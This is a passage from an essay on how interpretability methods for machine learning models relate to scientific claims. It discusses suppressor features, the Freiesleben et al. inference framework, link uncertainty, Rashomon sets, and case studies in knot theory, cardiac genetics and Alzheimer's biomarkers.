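It may not be necessary for discovery, though. Suppose Y is the product of two independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither feature alone is associated with Y, but together they determine it. A technique with the property would have to give both features a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues themselves say scientists hope to discover in this way that a disease depends on a complex interaction between unknown genes, but the property could rule out those genes. Martin and Haufe accept that scoring features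 one at a time is not enough.

An attempt to extend Pattern to more complicated models has the same problem. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, fit a linear model around one input and measure how each feature varies with that linear model's output in nearby data. They use the model's output instead of the true answers because the true answers would explain "the task, not the model". In their example, two features matter jointly and a third is a suppressor. The technique correctly gives only the suppressor a score of zero, but neither of the other two features is associated with the target by itself, so this correct result violates the property as stated.

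### Why an auditor needs the suppressor's score

An auditor has good reason to want to know that a model uses X₂. Suppose X₂ is the patient's sex and X₁ is the level of the substance in the blood. If the laboratory starts to correct its results for sex, X₁ becomes equal to Y, but the model still adds X₂. Its output becomes Y + X₂, which is 0 for half of the patients, and its accuracy falls to 75%. An auditor who had seen a score of zero for sex would have had no warning of this drop.

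Deleting the patient's sex from the model to make it fairer would also be a mistake. The output would then be X₁ = Y − X₂, so a sick patient with X₂ = 1 would get the same score as a healthy patient with X₂ = −1. The deletion would make the output depend on sex, although the complete model's output is independent of it.

Haufe and colleagues accept that people have different questions. A developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, so that they can remove the rest, and a suppressor belongs on that list. A regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring decisions, which also depends on how the attribute relates to other variables in the data. They object to using one score to answer both questions, and the auditor's case is consistent with that. The auditor needs the faithful score to find out that the model uses sex as a feature, and then needs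 to know how sex, the blood level and the disease are related to decide whether that is a problem.

### What "the model uses this feature" can mean

Haufe and colleagues use their example to question the idea of a model "using a feature". The phrase is still meaningful, but it can refer to several facts. The table compares the suppressor with the ignored feature in the model f = x₁.

| Possible meaning | Suppressor X₂, model X₁ + X₂ | Correlated x₂, model x₁ |
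|---|---|---|
| Changing only its entry changes the output | Yes | No |
| The output tends to differ between cases with different values of it | No | Yes |
| The model predicts less accurately without it | Yes | No |
| Changing it in the world changes the output | No | Only if it influences x₁ |

As a claim about computation, saying that a model uses a feature naturally means that changing only that feature's entry can change the output. Researchers can test this without knowing anything about the data, and interventional Shapley values give no credit to features that are unused in this sense. But people who object to a lender "using" race may also care whether its decisions differ by race, and a model can do well on one of these standards and badly on the other. In the medical example, deleting sex from the model would satisfy a rule against using it as an input, but would make the scores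 differ between men and women who are equally healthy.

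## When a faithful account of a model supports a claim about the world

Even a complete and correct account of a model describes only the model. To reach a conclusion about patients or genes, researchers also need evidence that the model is right about the world in the relevant respect, and an estimate of how wrong it might be. If the conclusion is about causes, they need causal assumptions or an experiment as well.

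### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from scientific inference. An auditor studies the model itself, perhaps to find faults or to check that it meets a legal standard. A scientist studies the model to learn about the phenomenon. The auditor is sceptical and has a standard to compare the model with, whereas the scientist has to trust the model because it is supposed to supply something they don't yet know. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a model several times before drawing scientific conclusions from it.

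Auditing a model and using it to learn about the world can require different techniques. Running the model on impossible inputs can help an auditor, but a scientist wants to know about cases that occur. For scientific inference, Freiesleben and colleagues therefore prefer techniques that fill in missing values from realistic cases, as the observational version of Shapley values does.

Their main example uses data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. An invented researcher, Laura, wants to know how language skills are related to maths skills. She starts with a linear model:

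predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Laura can interpret both fitted numbers as facts about students. A student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has a predicted maths grade of 10.46, and each additional point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in maths (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). She then trains a neural network on all the features in the data, including age and parents' education, which reduces the average squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about students, so Freiesleben and colleagues treat the network as a whole, as a function from inputs to predictions.

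### Five steps from a network to a claim about students

1. Formalise the question. Laura asks for the average maths grade Y among students with a given Portuguese grade P, which is Q = E[Y | P].
2. Show that the best possible predictor could answer it. If training minimises squared error, the best predictor m gives the average maths grade of students who share all the features X. Averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, Q = E[m(X) | P].
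3. Define a property descriptor, a rule that turns any model into an answer. Laura applies the same averaging to her trained network m̂, so g(m̂) = E[m̂(X) | P]. The rule must be continuous, so that a network close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the right one.
4. Estimate the answer from the available data. Laura averages the network's predictions over the students she has. She also adds copies of them with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, because she considers the grades noisy.
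5. Quantify the uncertainty.

The second step rules out many questions before anyone examines a network. If researchers could not answer a question even with a perfect predictor, they won't answer it with a faithful explanation of an imperfect one.

The last step separates two errors:

model error = distance between g(m) and g(m̂)

estimation error = distance between g(m̂) and ĝ(m̂)

Here ĝ is the estimate from the data. Suppose students with a 12 in Portuguese really average 11.0 in maths. The network's predictions for all such students would average 10.5, but for the few in Laura's data they average 10.2. Of the 0.8-point error, 0.5 comes from the network and 0.3 from the small sample. A perfectly faithful explanation would remove only the 0.3, because it would give the network's average prediction for all such students, which is 10.5.

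Laura can't measure either error directly, since she doesn't know the true average. She can ask how large they are likely to be. If we measure distance by the squared difference, then

expected model error = (g(m) − average of g(m̂))² + variance of g(m̂)

expected estimation error = variance of ĝ(m̂)

The average and variance in the first line are over networks trained on many datasets, and the variance in the second is over many samples of students. Laura can estimate both variances by resampling her data and retraining.

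Laura can't estimate the squared term, the bias, because she would need to know the best predictor. To construct a confidence interval that covers both errors, she must therefore assume that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the networks it produces would on average equal the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption "strong and unfortunately not testable". Suppose maths grades fell sharply among students with more than 17 in Portuguese, but training always smoothed out the drop. Every retrained network would make the same mistake, so the variance would be small and Laura would get a narrow interval around the wrong number.

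In the example, maths grades rise clearly with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, and the intervals there are narrow. Few students fall outside that range, and the true values there could be far from the estimates. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the averaging.

Laura could have skipped the network and averaged the students' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to calculate the answer. A model is useful when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, because its predictions can then substitute for the missing outcomes.

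### From association to cause

Laura's result does not show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Suppose that Portuguese has no effect on maths, but half the students work hard, which raises their maths grade from 10 to 14. Of the hard-working students, 80% get a high grade in Portuguese, compared with 20% of the others.

| Calculation | Maths grade, high Portuguese | Maths grade, low Portuguese | Difference |
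|---|---|---|---|
| Average the students who have each grade | 13.2 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Set everyone's Portuguese grade, model knows who works hard | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Set everyone's Portuguese grade, model doesn't know | 13.2 | 10.8 | 2.4 |

The first row answers Laura's question correctly. The second row gives the effect of tutoring. To calculate it, we enter the same Portuguese grade for every student, leave their other features unchanged and average the predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this gives a causal effect if the model is the best predictor and its features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, the other features must account for the common causes of both grades and must not include anything that the Portuguese grade affects.

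In the third row, nobody recorded who works hard, so the same calculation wrongly puts the effect of tutoring at 2.4 points. Testing the predictions would not reveal the mistake, because each model is the best possible for its features. Only knowledge about schools, or a trial of tutoring, could show that the data leave out a common cause.

### Is the obstacle the model or the link?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a network without knowing in detail how the network works. The main obstacle, in Sullivan's view, is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

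Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model is fully transparent and anyone can follow it, but by itself it shows only that mild preferences could produce segregation. To show that such preferences do produce it, researchers needed evidence about real people, and they found only limited evidence, many years later.

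Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan considers the link strong.

Another model, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, how often patients were tested did not help identify who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. An explanation that gave weight to those tests could be faithful to Deep Patient and still be a poor guide to how diseases develop.

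The last network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people had described themselves as gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Since these have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, the network's accuracy was no evidence for the theory.

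These cases show that the link matters, but they do not show that opacity is unimportant. Medical knowledge links a mole's appearance to cancer, but it does not show that a particular network relies on the mole. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on coloured patches was supported by the same medical knowledge, yet its link to the disease was broken. Researchers found the fault by experimenting on the network. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some high-level knowledge of a network and suggests that saliency maps can provide enough of it. However, several kinds of saliency map have failed tests of whether they depend on the network's training.

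Sullivan also compares a network's hidden details to the way a climate model computes factorials, which climate scientists can safely ignore. The comparison is weak because the scientists already know that this part of the program should compute factorials, whereas finding out what function a neural network has learned is a large part of the problem.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, raises a different objection, that Sullivan overstates how much networks trained on real data explain. Such a network starts with evidence but lacks a mechanism, unlike Schelling's model, which proposes a mechanism that initially lacked evidence. Jensen calls this gap in what we know about networks "mechanism uncertainty". On this view, Deep Patient's accuracy may show that certain records and diseases go together, but scientists still don't know why.

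Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives transparency a larger role. It argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger external validation and a better view of the model's inferences. This seems right, because researchers can't test whether the features a network relies on matter in the world until they know which features those are.

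### Many models that predict equally well

Suppose the activity of two genes always rises and falls together. One model predicts a disease from the first gene and another from the second, and both are equally accurate. Someone who explains both models faithfully will name a different gene for each. Statisticians call the existence of many good models for the same data the Rashomon effect. A scientist who explains only one of these models may therefore report a result that depends on how that model happened to be trained.

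Some questions don't have this problem. If two networks make nearly the same predictions for real students, Laura will get nearly the same answer to her question from either one, however differently they calculate it. But scientists often want to know which features matter, and that can differ between equally accurate models.

One response is to examine all the good models together. Researchers choose a tolerance ε and keep every model f that satisfies

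loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

where the loss is the quantity that training minimises. For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists the complete set and calculates each feature's importance in every tree. If even the lowest value is high, every good tree needs the feature. If even the highest is low, none of them relies on it much. Each of the two genes would have a range starting at zero, which correctly shows that a good model can do without either one.

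The best single tree can be quite unrepresentative of good trees in general. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much worse the trees became without them, and compared the ranking from the best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 good ones. The rank correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset. Using the best 100 trees raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.64.

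The set of good models can change a great deal with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times. Some resamples had only ten good models and others had more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across good models, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so the variable seemed essential. Two researchers could therefore use the same method on samples from the same source and reach opposite conclusions.

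This is the kind of problem that the stability requirement in Yu and Kumbier's framework is meant to catch. A conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data and the analysis. Researchers broadly agree on that idea, but not on how to measure stability. Donnelly and colleagues build it into their measure of importance. For a variable j and any level k, they calculate

RIDⱼ(k) = average over resamples of (share of good models in which j's importance is at most k)

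Suppose the importance is at most 0.1 in two of the four good models from one resample, and in none of the ten from another. Then RIDⱼ(0.1) is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has.

Donnelly and colleagues connect this measure to the world by assuming that if the good models predict about as well as the true process, they also give each variable about the same importance as the true process does. This assumption fails in the example of the two genes. If only the first gene affects the disease, the model that uses the second still predicts perfectly but gets the importance of both wrong.

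Agreement among good models makes an accident of training less likely, but it can't rule out a misleading pattern in the records they all learn from. Accurate models of the pneumonia data would probably agree that asthma lowers the risk, and resampling the patients would not change that. Donnelly and colleagues used their method to identify a gene, LINC00486, whose activity helps predict HIV levels. Nobody had previously studied the gene in connection with HIV. The finding is a good reason to investigate it, but the analysis can't show what the gene does.

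### Testing the claim outside the model

Knot theory is an unusually clear case because mathematicians can prove the final claim. A knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe it with quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. One of these, the signature σ, comes from algebra, while others describe the geometry of the space around the knot.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*) suspected an undiscovered connection between the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots. They trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then used gradients to find which inputs affected the network most, and three stood out. A second network given only those three did almost as well. This confirmed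 that the three contain most of the relevant information about the signature, whether or not the first network had used them in the way the gradients suggested.

The mathematicians combined the three quantities into a new one, the natural slope, which turned out to be close to twice the signature. One knot, for example, has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. They conjectured that the gap is never larger than a fixed multiple of the volume of the space around the knot, plus a constant:

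|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The researchers themselves constructed counterexamples from a special family of braids. In Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, they proved a corrected version for every hyperbolic knot, the broad class they were studying:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

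Here r, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. The formula allows a larger gap when r is small. In practice r is rarely very small, which helps explain why the simpler conjecture had seemed to fit the data so well.

In biology, an experiment has to take the place of the proof. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) looks for genetic variants that jointly affect the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. The team, which included Yu, used heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people, narrowed 15 million variants to 1,405 and trained many decision trees to distinguish high from low heart mass. Following the stability requirement, they looked for variants that repeatedly appeared together along the same path through a tree. They identified three interactions, all involving the region near a gene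 called CCDC141.

The model was only 55% accurate on two groups of equal size, so its predictions alone would be weak support for any claim about hearts. The researchers therefore silenced pairs of genes in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. If silencing one gene shrinks the cells by 5% and silencing another shrinks them by 3%, silencing both should shrink them by about 8% unless the genes interact. When the researchers silenced CCDC141 together with either TTN or IGF1R, the effect on cell size differed from the sum of the two genes' separate effects.

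This is much better evidence than the model's accuracy, but what it shows most directly is that the genes interact in heart cells. It doesn't establish whether common variants near those genes interact in the same way in people, because silencing a gene is usually a much larger change than a common variant makes.

The more recent *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines Pleiades, a model of DNA with 7 billion weights. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood of 81 people. Goodfire applied a sparse autoencoder and found that nine of its candidate features accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on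 methylation, chemical marks on the DNA.

Goodfire then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from another study. The table shows the probability that each classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person.

| Information used | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
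| Fragment length, methylation and the cells' type of origin | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, on people whose samples had a different history. But with only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap considerably, so the test doesn't establish that fragment length is the better signal. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. Larger studies could settle whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, but finding out why would take laboratory experiments.

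### A confirmed hypothesis and an unfaithful explanation

None of these follow-up tests required the original explanation to be faithful. If the sparse autoencoder had misdescribed Pleiades, the simple classifier would still have scored 0.78 on the same 25 people. A technique might name a gene that the model ignores, and an experiment might then show that the gene matters. The experiment would confirm the hypothesis about the gene, but the explanation of the model would still be false.

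In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede uses the knot theorem to make this point. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a hypothesis from what justifies believing it. The proof of the theorem does not mention the network or its gradients, so doubts about either are no reason to doubt the theorem. Duede adds that the mathematicians could have found the three quantities by trying different combinations of inputs. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a critical review, says that identifying those quantities was all that machine learning contributed, and that deep learning doesn't usually outperform simpler methods on this kind of problem.

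A successful follow-up is therefore weak evidence for the technique that suggested it. A long record of the technique's suggestions succeeding more often than those from simpler statistics would be better evidence. Even then, the technique might be good at finding promising hypotheses without being faithful to the model. Failures are ambiguous too, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken model will suggest false hypotheses.

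*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined in practice. Scientists judge which outputs are reliable enough to investigate partly by how well earlier ones turned out. This objection doesn't affect the knot theorem, but it matters to a laboratory that can afford to test only five genes out of a thousand. Faithful explanations of an accurate model should give the laboratory a better list of genes to test. With an unfaithful technique, it may use up its budget before it reaches the right gene.

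Duede's argument applies only when scientists use a network to find a hypothesis and then justify it in some other way. Duede accepts this limit. When a doctor acts directly on a network's diagnosis, there may be no later proof or experiment to rely on, so the reasons behind the diagnosis matter again.
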